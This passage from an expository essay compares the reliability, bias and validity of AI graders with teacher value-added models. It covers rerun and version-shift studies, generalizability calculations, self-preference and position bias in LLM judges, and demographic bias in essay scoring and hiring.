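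The verdict-only instructions were also far more repeatable, and reruns changed only 5.6 percent of results. A developer who compared instructions only by rerunning them would pick these without knowing whether the extra ties were correct.

Other studies disagree about how much wording matters. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tests graders on AI agents' use of software tools. Replacing a structured rubric with a one-sentence instruction lowered one grader's agreement with the reference verdicts by 4.8 to 6.5 percentage points. This was a larger change than rerunning the grader produced, but its size depended on which grader assessed which system. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) found that the choice among three common prompting styles explained little of the variation in scores. It seems safest for developers to test the wording for each task.

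Changing the grader usually affects a score more than rerunning the same one. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 (both from 2026), each score 977 Portuguese-language practice essays for Brazil's national school exam. Each model scored every essay three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human marks, and the harshest averaged 189 points below. Two trained human raters of English essays differed by about 1 percent of the scale, while the AI graders' averages on the same essays were spread over 15 to 33 percent of it.

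The usual check on an essay grader, its correlation with human marks, would not have revealed this. All 12 models had correlations of 0.47 to 0.56, and a correlation does not change if a grader takes 100 points off every essay.

Graders also differ in which work they prefer. Yorke measured agreement between graders on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Two runs of GPT-4.1 agreed at 0.76, but GPT-4.1 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at only 0.55 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.44. Ayyagari listed 15 expectations about which of two systems would rank higher, such as a developer's larger model beating its smaller one. Twelve held in every run of Gemini, but only eight held for every grader that assessed them.

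*CyclicJudge* (2026) found that these differences made up more than 94 percent of the variance in benchmark scores at the default setting. Adding questions reduces the effect of which questions happen to be in the benchmark, but it doesn't average out a grader's harshness, because a harsh grader marks every answer harshly.

A new version of a grader is in effect a new grader, even if its name barely changes. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested three upgrades of openly available models on a fixed set of machine-learning research proposals and compared which proposals each version would place in the top 30 percent. The upgrade from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 replaced 37 percent of the selection, Gemma 3 to 4 replaced 39 percent, and Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 replaced 59 percent. Some of these changes would have occurred if the same version had been run twice, since the graders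 did not run at temperature zero.

The new Mistral version gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score, which made the score useless. It still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, and it could tell sound proposals from flawed ones when it only had to list defects. The fault did not appear when the same model reviewed computer code, so a test on code would not have revealed the problem with proposals.

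Zhang and Yang separate three kinds of change because each needs a different response. If every score moves by a similar amount, the user can convert old scores to the new scale. If the order changes, no conversion works, and the user has to score everything again. If the new version gives most items one identical score, the user should not adopt it for that task. They propose a check of about 200 calls on known examples before any switch. They set the check's thresholds after seeing some of their results, but its diagnosis then matched the kind of change in two later upgrades.

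In Sunkavalli's study, all five version changes shifted the average mark. The largest, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, lowered it by 133 points. A school that switched mid-year would have seen its marks drop steeply even if its students wrote no worse. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would usually reveal four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest, 19 points, would take about 100 essays.

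Pinning a version avoids the problem only while the provider keeps offering that version, and one provider withdrew a grader midway through Sunkavalli's study. Upgrading does not guarantee better grading. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found no reliable gain in accuracy between neighbouring releases of the MiniMax model.

### Adding up the sources of error

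Generalizability theory, which educational researchers developed for human raters, combines these sources of error in one calculation. The user first decides which conditions would be equally acceptable, such as different wordings or different graders. The user then runs an experiment that varies those conditions, and estimates how much of the total variance in scores comes from each condition and how much from the work itself. The variance from the work is the signal, and the rest is error.

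In an invented example, the response accounts for 0.60 of the variance, the wording for 0.15, the grader for 0.15 and the run for 0.10. With w wordings, g graders and n runs of each pairing:

reliability = 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.15 ÷ w + 0.15 ÷ g + 0.10 ÷ (w × g × n))

| Design | Calls per response | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wording, one grader, one run | 1 | 0.60 ÷ 1.00 | 0.60 |
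| One wording, one grader, ten runs | 10 | 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.01) | 0.66 |
| Three wordings, three graders, one run each | 9 | 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.011) | 0.84 |

Averaging ten runs removes most of the run-to-run noise but does not reduce the errors from the wording and the grader, so even unlimited runs could not raise the reliability above 0.67. Spreading nine calls over different wordings and graders reduces all three errors.

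Sunkavalli's measurements give a similar result. The essays and their topics accounted for 60.2 percent of the variance. Differences between graders accounted for 32.0 percent: 16.7 from overall severity, 14.3 from disagreement about particular essays and 1.0 from disagreement about topics. Reruns accounted for the remaining 7.8 percent. With these shares, a single run of one grader has a reliability of 0.60. Averaging ten runs of that grader raises it to 0.65, while averaging one run from each of three graders raises it to 0.82.

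These figures count a grader's severity as error, which is right if students have to reach a fixed mark. If one grader marks everyone and only the order matters, severity no longer counts as error because it affects all students alike, and the reliability of a single run rises to about 0.72.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) uses simulated data to show that a rerun test can overstate reliability. Repeated runs of the same setup agreed at 0.93, but the reliability of one setup was only 0.74 when other wordings and graders also counted as acceptable. Five runs of that setup raised reliability to 0.78, while four calls spread over two wordings and two graders raised it to 0.88.

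Reliability also depends on what the user wants to claim. Kishore's largest panel, with four wordings and three graders, had a reliability of 0.93 when the graders were treated as a sample of all capable graders. If the user only wants to know the scores those three graders would give, their disagreements no longer count as error and the reliability is 0.98. An employer who tells applicants that any competent grader would have agreed needs the 0.93 figure.

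### A coefficient that mostly describes the answers

Some reliability statistics need only one run and no gold labels (the true verdicts). Zhu tested one called KR-20, which measures whether answers that pass one line of a checklist also tend to pass the others. On Zhu's science answers, KR-20 was 0.5223 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.5231 for the gold labels. By this measure, an error-free scorer looked about as reliable as Haiku, which got 4.72 percent of the lines wrong.

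The formula explains why:

KR-20 = K ÷ (K − 1) × (1 − sum of p(1 − p) ÷ variance of the total scores)

K is the number of checklist lines, here ten, and p is the share of answers that satisfy a given line. In Zhu's set, p was about 0.55 for each line, so the sum is 10 × 0.55 × 0.45, or 2.48. The true total scores had a standard deviation of 2.16, so their variance was 4.67. This gives 10 ÷ 9 × (1 − 2.48 ÷ 4.67), or 0.52. If the answers had been more alike, with a standard deviation of 1.6, the same error-free scorer would have got 0.04.

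The coefficient is therefore high when the answers include both very good and very bad ones, and low when they are all similar in quality. In Zhu's simulations, with the grader's error rate fixed at 4.72 percent, changing only the spread of the answers raised the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. A grader with a 20 percent error rate scored about 0.45, the same as one with a 10 percent error rate, when it graded a more varied set of answers.

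The match to two decimal places was partly luck. If Haiku's errors had been random, its coefficient would have been about 0.47, but they clustered within answers, which raised it. Zhu tested one grader on 180 usable answers to 13 questions, so the data provide little evidence about AI graders in general, though the argument about the formula does not depend on that evidence.

This matters because researchers are starting to read such coefficients as facts about graders. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use a different coefficient, treat values above 0.7 as acceptable, and take a low value as a sign that a model cannot grade. Zhu objects that this coefficient also rises and falls with the spread of the answers. Zhu advises reporting the spread alongside any such figure and, where gold labels exist, the value that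 an error-free scorer would get. To learn about the grader itself, a user needs gold labels or has to vary the grader's instructions.

The same caution applies to Sunkavalli's shares, because the study chose essays to span the range of human marks. It also applies to value-added scores, whose reliability depends on how much the teachers really differ.

### Whether averaging and error margins carry over

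Averaging a teacher's ratings over several years works because the students, the test and the school's circumstances change each year. Rerunning an AI grader changes almost nothing, so it is closer to marking the same exam paper twice. Averaging can work for AI graders too, and takes far less time than waiting three years, but only if the user also varies the graders and the wording of the prompt.

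Even then, adding votes mainly makes scores steadier rather than more accurate. Yang and colleagues found that the errors in repeated votes by the same grader had a correlation of 0.66 to 0.97, depending on the grader. On a test with difficult pairs of answers, going from one vote to five raised the smallest model's accuracy only from 46.3 to 48.2 percent. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent. Generalizability calculations cannot detect an error that all the graders share.

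The practice of publishing error margins also applies to AI judges, provided the margins cover the right sources of error. Ayyagari found that, in a ranking of ten systems, the data could not reliably separate two to seven of the nine pairs of neighbouring systems, depending on the grader and the benchmark. Most of this uncertainty came from the limited number of prompts, so even a perfectly consistent grader would not remove it. Ayyagari proposes that leaderboards run each grader at least five times, use more than one grader, publish intervals and state which neighbouring systems are too close to rank reliably.

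The margin of error on an individual's mark can more than double depending on which sources of variation it includes. In Sunkavalli's data, the standard error of a single essay mark is about 43 points out of 1,000 from reruns alone, and about 98 when differences between graders are included. A school that calculated its margin by running one grader several times would report the smaller figure, even though a different grader could easily give the same essay a mark 100 points higher or lower.

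## Testing whether the score is biased

A score can be consistent and still be biased, as Ms Reyes's would be if many of her students had private tutors every year. To find bias, researchers need separate evidence of what the score should have been. For a teacher, they need evidence of how the same students would have done with another teacher, and for an AI grader, evidence of how good the work really was.

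### Teachers who "affect" the past

Value-added models assume that anything schools consider when assigning students to teachers, if it also affects progress, is in the model or closely related to something in it. The assignment need not be random. Principals consider many things that no model includes. In a survey of Arizona elementary schools that Koedel and colleagues describe, principals mentioned how students got on with particular teachers and classmates, and what parents wanted. This does not prove that the ratings are biased, because last year's test score may already reflect much of what the principal knows.

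In *Do Value-Added Models Add Value?*, Rothstein (2007) found a way to test the assumption with ordinary school data. A fifth-grade teacher cannot change what students learned in fourth grade. If a value-added model shows such an effect, the school must have sorted students into fifth-grade classes in a way that was related to their earlier progress. Rothstein found that fifth-grade teachers had nearly as large an "effect" on fourth-grade gains as on fifth-grade gains. *Teacher Quality in Educational Production* (Rothstein 2008, published in a journal in 2010) applied the test to three widely used models with data from North Carolina, and all three failed.

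This kind of sorting can distort scores because unusual gains tend not to last. A student who makes an unusually large gain in fourth grade, partly through luck on test day, usually gains less in fifth. A teacher who receives many such students can look weak, and one whose students have just had a bad year can look strong. More data would not remove the error if the school kept assigning students the same way.

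But the test can also fail a model that has no bias. *Assessing the "Rothstein Falsification Test"* (Goldhaber and Chaplin, 2015) showed how this happens. Suppose two students both scored 50 in third grade, and in fourth grade one scores 60 and the other 50. For fifth grade, the school puts the higher scorer in class A and the lower scorer in class B. The teacher of class A now seems to have raised a fourth-grade score by ten points. But a model that predicts fifth-grade scores from fourth-grade scores already accounts for this difference. If the school considered nothing else, the model's predictions for both classes are fair, so the test has correctly detected sorting that doesn't bias the model. (The same sorting would bias a gain-score model, which expects both students to improve equally.) Goldhaber and Chaplin also found that the test could produce large "effects" of future teachers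 even when students were assigned to classrooms at random.

Kinsler (2012), in *Assessing Rothstein's critique of teacher value-added models*, reanalyzed data on the same North Carolina students. Rothstein's tests perform poorly in small samples. After correcting for this and letting teachers' effects last for a realistic time, Kinsler no longer found evidence against the assumption about class lists. This is only limited reassurance, because Kinsler also found that none of these tests works well when the model of how students learn is wrong. Rothstein accepted part of the criticism. According to Koedel and colleagues, he told other researchers that his findings were "neither necessary nor sufficient" for bias.

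### Random assignment and teachers who move

A more direct test is to assign classes to teachers at random, as Thomas Kane and Douglas Staiger did in a study published in 2008. They calculated teachers' value-added scores from earlier years, randomly assigned whole classes within pairs of teachers, and checked whether the old scores predicted the new results. The result is a coefficient, which is 1 if the scores predict a ten-point gap between paired teachers' classes and the actual gap averages ten points. If the actual gap averages only seven points, the coefficient is 0.7, which suggests that some of the old difference came from the students.

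Koedel and colleagues report coefficients of 0.85 in mathematics and 0.99 in reading for the version closest to the standard two-step model. A much larger experiment that Kane and others published in 2013 gave 1.04 and 0.70, using a combined measure of teaching in which value-added scores had most of the weight. None of the four coefficients differed from 1 by more than chance could explain, but the error margins were so wide that neither experiment could rule out fairly large biases. The choice of model also mattered, since a model of score levels with a term for every student predicted poorly in the 2008 data.

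Both experiments also compared teachers only within the same school, and only where the principal was willing to let a lottery decide between two teachers. They therefore provide little evidence about differences between schools, or about the classes that principals most wanted to arrange themselves.

Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff (2014) used a much larger dataset, covering 21 years in a big urban district. They first linked students to their parents' tax records, which gave them family income, home ownership, retirement saving, marital status and the mother's age at the child's birth. School districts normally have none of this information, but leaving it out biased the scores by only about 0.2 percent. Although the information helped predict students' results, the usual controls already captured much of it, and the rest was almost unrelated to which teacher a student had.

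They then looked at what happened when teachers moved. Suppose a grade has three equal classes, and one teacher leaves for another school. If her score is 0.3 standard deviations above her replacement's, the grade's average result should fall by 0.1. The researchers calculated the scores from other years, so the results they were predicting could not influence the prediction. On average, actual changes were 2.6 percent smaller than predicted, so the grade in the example would fall by 0.097 instead of 0.1. This shortfall is called the forecast bias, and the upper end of its error margin was below 10 percent. Because some teachers changed schools, the test also covered sorting between schools.

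Rothstein replied that changes in staff were also related to students' scores in the previous grade, before the new teachers had taught them, which suggested that the students were changing along with the teachers. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff agreed that this relationship existed but attributed it to the way they had calculated teachers' scores. For example, a teacher who moves from fourth to fifth grade in the same school may have taught some of the new fifth-graders the year before. When they excluded such moves, most of the relationship with earlier scores disappeared, while the effect on current scores hardly changed. They also reproduced Rothstein's results in simulated data that met all their assumptions.

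The two sides also disagreed about how to treat teachers who had no score from other years. Rothstein gave them the average score and found more bias. Chetty and colleagues argued that this step created the bias, because teachers in the same school and grade tend to have similar scores. In grades with little or no missing data, their estimate of the bias stayed close to zero. A study of Los Angeles by Kane, Staiger and Andrew Bacher-Hicks used the same method and also found no bias.

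Koedel and colleagues conclude that the strongest studies show no meaningful bias from sorting. Their review is not neutral, because Rockoff, who co-wrote it, is a party to the dispute. Even so, the evidence is fairly strong that the scores predict well on average in the districts and grades researchers have studied, mostly grades 4 to 8. But high schools sort students more strictly, and high stakes could create a new bias by changing how principals draw up class lists.

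Scores can predict accurately on average and still be wrong for individual teachers. Suppose two teachers both have a score of +2 points, but their real effects are +4 and 0. Their students will gain two points on average, as predicted, so the forecast bias is zero even though both scores are wrong.

### Height, and the Los Angeles ratings

Researchers can also test for bias by running the same calculation on an outcome that teachers cannot influence, which is called a placebo test. *Teacher Effects on Student Achievement and Height* (Bitler, Corcoran, Domina and Penner, 2021) applied this test to the heights of New York City students. Teachers' estimated "effects" on height varied nearly as much as their estimated effects on mathematics and reading.

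Further analysis showed that most of the variation in the placebo test was noise and not the result of sorting. In any set of small classes, some will by chance contain several children who grew quickly that year. A wide spread of raw teacher effects is therefore poor evidence that teachers really differ, unless the analyst has subtracted the part due to chance. As with Rothstein's test, failing the placebo test did not by itself show the cause.

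In August 2010 the *Los Angeles Times* published value-added ratings of about 6,000 individual elementary school teachers. *Due Diligence and the Evaluation of Teachers* (Briggs and Domingue, 2011) reanalysed the data with a model that added a longer history of each student's test results and more information about classmates and schools. Only 46 percent of teachers kept the same rating on the five-level scale in reading, compared with 61 percent in mathematics. Of the teachers whom the fuller model rated effective in reading, the newspaper had rated about 8 percent ineffective.

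Briggs and Domingue also found that the newspaper's model failed the test on future teachers, though Goldhaber and Chaplin's work makes that weaker evidence. The changed ratings are harder to dismiss, although they do not prove that the fuller model was right, and some teachers must have changed level only because they were near a boundary. Parents read these ratings as facts about named people, yet more than half the reading ratings depended on the analyst's choice of controls. This is compatible with low forecast bias, because two models can predict equally well on average and still disagree about individual teachers.

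### When an AI grader favours its own answers

If a grader ranks its own model's answers first nine times out of ten, it may be biased, or those answers may be the best. Researchers testing for self-preference therefore have to separate the grader's bias from the quality of the answers, much as Rothstein's critics and defenders had to separate teachers' effects from differences among their students.

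In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found that the difference between the average score a grader gave its own family's answers and the average it gave other families' answers mostly reflected which family wrote better answers. They had four families of openly available models grade pairs of answers from all four families, though no model graded its own answers. A win counted as 1 and a loss as 0. The Qwen grader gave Qwen answers an average of 0.620 and other families' answers 0.460, a difference of 0.160. The difference for the Yi grader was −0.004. If these differences measured bias, Qwen would show strong favouritism and Yi almost none. But across the four families, the differences had a correlation of 0.95 with the strength of the answers.

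Comparing different graders on the same answers corrects for this. Qwen's own grader scored Qwen's answers 0.076 higher than the other three graders did, whose average was 0.544. Yi's own grader gave Yi's answers 0.497, while the other three graders averaged 0.421. That difference is also 0.076, so the bias was the same size in both families, but Yi's weaker answers had hidden it. All four families scored higher with their own grader, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

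These were older and mostly small models, but newer models show the same preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each model then scored and ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote each one. All eight models favoured their own answers, ranking them on average 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did.

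The results for four of the graders show why the choice of measure matters:

| Grader | Places higher than other graders put its answers | Extra points it gave them (0–5 scale) | Share of rival answers it ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | 0.64 | 30.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

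GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than other graders did but ranked them much higher, presumably because it graded every model harshly and its rivals even more so. The other graders also thought Claude Opus 5 wrote the best answers and the Qwen models the worst, which may explain why Opus looks the most biased and the Qwen models look modest in the last column, the simplest measure. Ranks also limit how much bias can show, because an answer near the top has little room to rise. Other graders put Opus's answers in about second place on average, so its bias of 0.97 was almost the largest possible.

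Random mistakes might explain some of the Qwen results. They push every answer towards the middle of the list, which helps weak answers whoever wrote them. But they do not explain the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most biased of the eight graders. The other graders already placed Sol's answers near the middle, at about 4.7 on average, while Sol's win rate implies that it placed them at about 1.7.

Comparing graders' scores for the same answer still does not establish which score is right. Sol's higher score for its own answer could be correct and the other seven models' scores too low, although it would be odd if all eight models were the most accurate graders of their own work. Ansari and colleagues planned to have doctors review the answers without knowing which model wrote them, but had not finished that check when they published.

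### Gold labels, and questions too hard to grade

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided this uncertainty by using criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains no commas or whether code passes a test. They counted how often the grader marked a criterion as met when the answer had failed it. They then divided the rate for the grader's own answers by the rate for unrelated models' answers. A ratio of 1 would mean no self-preference.

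On the coding tasks, most of the 12 graders had a ratio clearly above 1. GPT-5's ratio was 20, although it misjudged only 3 percent of the tests. On the instruction-following tasks, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were further above 1 than chance could explain. Clear, objective criteria therefore did not prevent self-preference. The bias was considerably worse when graders compared two answers directly than when they checked one answer against a list.

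Such ratios can still mislead, because a model's own failures come only from questions it could not solve. A grader that misunderstood a problem when answering it may well misunderstand it again when grading, and would then pass anyone's wrong answer. Pombal and colleagues say that the bias persists after they control for difficulty and the grader's skill, but another study suggests that a closely matched control can remove most of it.

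That study, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026), took questions on which the grader's own answer was worse than a rival's and measured how likely the grader was to choose its own answer anyway. It then replaced the grader's answer with an equally wrong one from a different model and measured again. Any preference that remained could not be for the grader's own work. On a set of mathematics problems, Qwen 2.5 72B chose its own wrong answers 54 percent of the time and other models' wrong answers about 34 percent of the time, a self-preference of 20 points. Llama 3.2 3B chose its own wrong answers 31 percent of the time, but other models' wrong answers even more often.

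In repeats of four earlier experiments, this control accounted for an average of 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference, and about half the results lost their statistical significance. The remaining 10.4 percent was unevenly spread, and larger models tended to keep more of it. Nearly all the graders were models from 2024 or earlier, and for open-ended tasks the "wrong" answers were those that other AI graders rated poorly. If some of the substitute answers came from related models, the control would also subtract part of any preference for the grader's own model family. The experiments show that studies without such a control can greatly exaggerate the bias, but because of these limits, the 10.4 percent does not measure how biased today's graders are.

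### Style, names and the words "your own"

Ansari and colleagues found that hiding names made very little difference to self-preference, which was 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 when they labelled every answer with the model that wrote it. Removing the scoring criteria did not weaken it. The graders seem to respond to something in the text itself, such as its style, layout or way of reasoning.

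One possible cause of this preference is familiarity. Awuni and colleagues calculated how predictable each answer was to each grader. On average, a grader assigned each word or word fragment in its own family's answers about twice the probability it assigned to those in other families' answers. When they adjusted for predictability, the estimated family preference fell by 61 percent. They do not treat this drop as proof that familiarity causes the preference, because a text might be predictable to a grader for the same reasons that the grader rates it highly.

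In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the work being judged. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from the same list of 200 written sentences. The models then graded these selections without seeing which model had made each one. Because every model used the same sentences, no selection had a recognisable writing style, although each model did have typical choices.

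Seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher marks on average than the others'. Kimi K2.6 gave its own 4.88 out of 7 and others 3.79, but nearly every other grader also rated Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the harshness of each grader, and left out two graders that gave almost everything similar marks. The average preference for a model's own selections was then 0.003 points, so familiar choices were evidently not enough to produce a bias.

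Labels biased the scores. In a second experiment, graders were told that a selection was "your own selection" or came from "another language model", and half the time this was false. The same work scored 0.43 points higher on average when it was labelled as the grader's own. All ten graders gave higher scores with this label, and it made no difference who had really made the selection. With research proposals, the label also raised overall scores by about 0.2 points out of ten, but it lowered the marks for feasibility.

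This seems to conflict with the finding that names barely matter. But a name such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" may affect a grader only if the grader connects the name with itself, while "your own" is unambiguous. A developer should keep both model names and phrases like "your own" out of the grader's instructions. Bias is a particular risk when a model reviews and revises its own drafts, because the instructions usually mention whose drafts they are.

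Since hiding names leaves most of the bias in place, a panel of graders from different developers is the better safeguard. On tasks with gold labels, Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five model families was at least as accurate as its members and less biased, though not free of bias. Reducing this bias matters when systems score close together. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, self-preference moved scores by up to 10 points, and GPT-5 rated itself about 4 points above the panel's estimate, which is itself a vote of AI graders rather than a gold label.

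### Position and length

When a grader compares two answers, it should choose the same one whichever comes first. In Awuni and colleagues' study, 55.4 percent of choices changed when the order of the answers changed. Gemma, the worst of the four graders, changed 78.8 percent of its choices.

Random mistakes cannot explain a figure above 50 percent. If a grader picks the answer it prefers with probability p each time, its two choices differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 0.5. A grader that always chose the first answer would change its choice every time the order was swapped. Gemma's figure matches that expected of a grader that chose the first answer about 88 percent of the time, regardless of what the answer said.

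The usual remedy for position bias is to have the judge compare the answers in both orders and count a changed choice as a tie. This stops position from helping either side, but it discards any information about which answer was better. In Ansari and colleagues' newer models, correcting for position left the estimate of self-preference unchanged.

Length is harder to deal with, because a longer answer can be more complete. Ansari and colleagues found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.3 places out of eight, after controlling for the question, the grader and the model that wrote the answer. In simulated consultations with patients, the rise was as much as three places. They also describe an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues that works like the placebo test on height. Some AI graders still gave long medical answers high scores when the researchers paired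 the answers with unrelated questions, so completeness cannot explain those scores.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compares four graders and finds that all but one, Skywork, prefer longer responses. Graders that often agree with human choices can still differ in such ways, so a developer has to test for these differences separately.

### When the work belongs to a person

With essays and job applications, the main concern is that a grader may treat some groups worse than others. A difference in average marks does not show whether this is happening, because the groups' work may differ, and no program can work out the true mark of an essay.

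Johnson and Zhang (2024), in *Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays*, compared marks from OpenAI's GPT-4o with human marks on more than 13,000 essays by American students. GPT-4o marked the essays about 0.9 points lower than humans did on a six-point scale overall, but about 1.1 points lower for Asian American and Pacific Islander students. Comparing two markers on the same essays removes differences in the writing, as in tests of self-preference, but it does not show whether GPT-4o was too harsh on this group or the human markers were too generous.

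*GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven programs that check whether a person or a machine wrote a text. On average, the programs wrongly classed more than half the essays from an English test for foreign students as machine-written, but they made few such errors with essays by American schoolchildren. The programs looked for predictable wording, which is common among people with a smaller vocabulary. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the foreign students' essays, these errors fell sharply. This suggests that the wording caused them, because the writers and their arguments stayed the same.

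*AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions About People Based on Their Dialect* (Hofmann et al., 2024) used matched texts to test for dialect bias. Language models were given statements in African American English and in standard American English, some of them with the same meaning, and asked what job the speaker was likely to have. The models guessed less prestigious jobs for the speakers of African American English. They were judging the speaker rather than marking the writing, but a model that screens applications does both.

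To test for bias in hiring, researchers change the name on an application and leave the rest as it is. The results vary. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) found that three models favoured names associated with white people in 85 percent of their tests, and women's names in only 11 percent. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An and colleagues (2025) gave other models about 361,000 applications with randomly chosen details. Women got higher scores than equally qualified men, and Black men got lower ones. The researchers estimated that these differences changed the chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points. The studies used different models and scoring methods, so an employer cannot assume that a finding about one grader applies to another.

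Self-preference can also affect job applicants, many of whom now use a language model to write or polish their applications. In *AI Self-Preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same model as the employer's grader were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own text. An applicant could be at a disadvantage for using a different model or for not using one.

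All these studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and current models may have smaller or different biases. The methods are still useful because an employer or school can repeat them on the grader it uses.

### Whether statistical adjustment carries over

Analysts adjust teachers' scores for students' backgrounds because they can rarely assign students to teachers at random. Users of AI graders can instead change a name, a label, the order of two answers or the grader itself while keeping everything else the same, so any consistent change in the score must come from what they changed. This test is as good as random assignment and takes very little effort. Adjustment is worth using mainly where no such experiment is possible, and there it has the same weaknesses as in the teacher models.

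One possible source of bias is noise in the controls. An unreliable measure of quality corrects too little for differences between answers, just as an error-prone test score from last year corrects too little for differences between students. When Awuni and colleagues added human verdicts to their calculation, the family preference hardly changed. But their two human raters agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs, so some real differences in quality may have gone uncorrected.

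An adjustment can also remove too much. A developer who subtracts the whole effect of length from a grader's scores will penalise answers that are longer because they are more thorough. The two-step value-added model can overcorrect for family income in the same way.

The result may also depend on choices that have little to do with the grader under test. In Chae and colleagues' blind experiment, the adjusted self-preference was 0.181 points with all ten graders, and a reader who saw only that figure would have concluded that the bias was real. It fell to 0.003 points without the two graders that barely distinguished between selections. A different statistical method that kept all ten also found no significant preference, which supports the lower figure.

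Matched edits reveal only the biases that someone thought to look for. A school, a sports club or a gap in employment can also suggest an applicant's background, and changing the name leaves these in place. The people affected can rarely run the test themselves. An employer can swap names on a thousand applications in an afternoon, but a rejected applicant usually has no access to the grader, even after bringing a discrimination suit.

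## Testing whether the score measures what it is meant to measure

Pittenger argued in the *Journal of Educational Psychology* in 1917 that judging teachers by their students' results would require measuring all the results of teaching and then isolating each teacher's contribution to them. Pittenger thought both were impossible. Amrein-Beardsley, Lavery and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluating the Validity Evidence Surrounding the Use of Value-Added Models* that attempts to isolate each teacher's effect have since flourished, while measuring all the results of teaching has received less attention.

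The research on bias concerns the second condition. Even if value-added models made no errors, a district would know only how much Ms Reyes raised scores on one mathematics test. The central dispute about validity is whether that effect is a good measure of her teaching.

### When the test changes

One check is to score the same teachers with different tests. John Papay (2011) calculated value-added scores from three reading tests in one large urban district. The rank correlations between the scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.58, so a teacher near the top on one test could easily be in the middle on another. AERA's *Trending Topic Research File*, a list of studies from the American Educational Research Association, cites test timing and measurement error as causes.

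Ratings based on the change in results from one spring to the next include the summer holiday, so teachers get credit or blame for whatever students learned or forgot before the school year began. Comparing autumn results with spring results leaves the summer out. Allison Atteberry and Daniel Mangan (2020) extended Papay's analysis to another group of students in grades 3 to 8 and again found low correlations between the two kinds of rating, whichever model they used.

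Noise explains part of this disagreement. In research that Loeb and Candelaria describe, scores from two random halves of the same teachers' students correlated at only 0.6, even on a single reading test. The top of Papay's range is therefore about what noise alone might produce, so the study is weak evidence that the three tests measured different skills. Whatever the cause, a teacher's rating still depended heavily on which test the district used.

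The scores are relative, so they also depend on the comparison group. In four urban districts, David Blazar, Erika Litke and Johanna Barmore (2016) found that teachers fell into different categories when compared across districts instead of within their own.

### Observers, principals and students

If value-added scores measure good teaching, they should agree with other measures of it. The Measures of Effective Teaching project, a large study funded by the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation, compared the scores with observers' ratings of lessons and with student surveys. Both were positively but not strongly related to the scores. Douglas Harris and colleagues studied 30 schools and found that principals' informal opinions of their teachers also correlated positively, but only weakly, with value-added scores.

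A weak correlation can mean that two measures capture different things, or just that both are noisy. The highest correlation that two noisy measures of the same quality can reach is:

highest correlation = √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

If a value-added score and a single classroom observation each have a reliability of 0.4, they would correlate at only 0.4 even if they measured the same thing. An observed correlation of 0.2 would then imply a true correlation of 0.5, which is considerably higher but still far from perfect agreement.

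Noise in the observations cannot explain everything, however. Pam Grossman and colleagues (2014) found that the relationship between one set of observation ratings and value-added scores depended on which test the scores came from. Heather Hill and colleagues (2011) studied 24 middle school mathematics teachers and found that those with higher value-added scores tended to know more mathematics and teach it better, which supports the scores. But the scores were also related to which students the teachers had, which should not matter.

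When two measures disagree, none of these comparisons shows which one is wrong. An observer may give a high score to a lively lesson from which students learn little, and a principal may rate a cooperative colleague too highly. Researchers therefore also looked at what happened to the students.

### Attendance, behaviour and arrests

In *What Do Test Scores Miss?*, Jackson (2018) calculated two value-added scores for ninth-grade teachers in North Carolina, one based on students' test results and the other on their behaviour, measured by absences, suspensions, course grades and whether they had to repeat the grade. The data covered about 574,000 students in 872 high schools between 2005 and 2012, according to *The Full Measure of a Teacher*, Jackson's article for general readers in Education Next.

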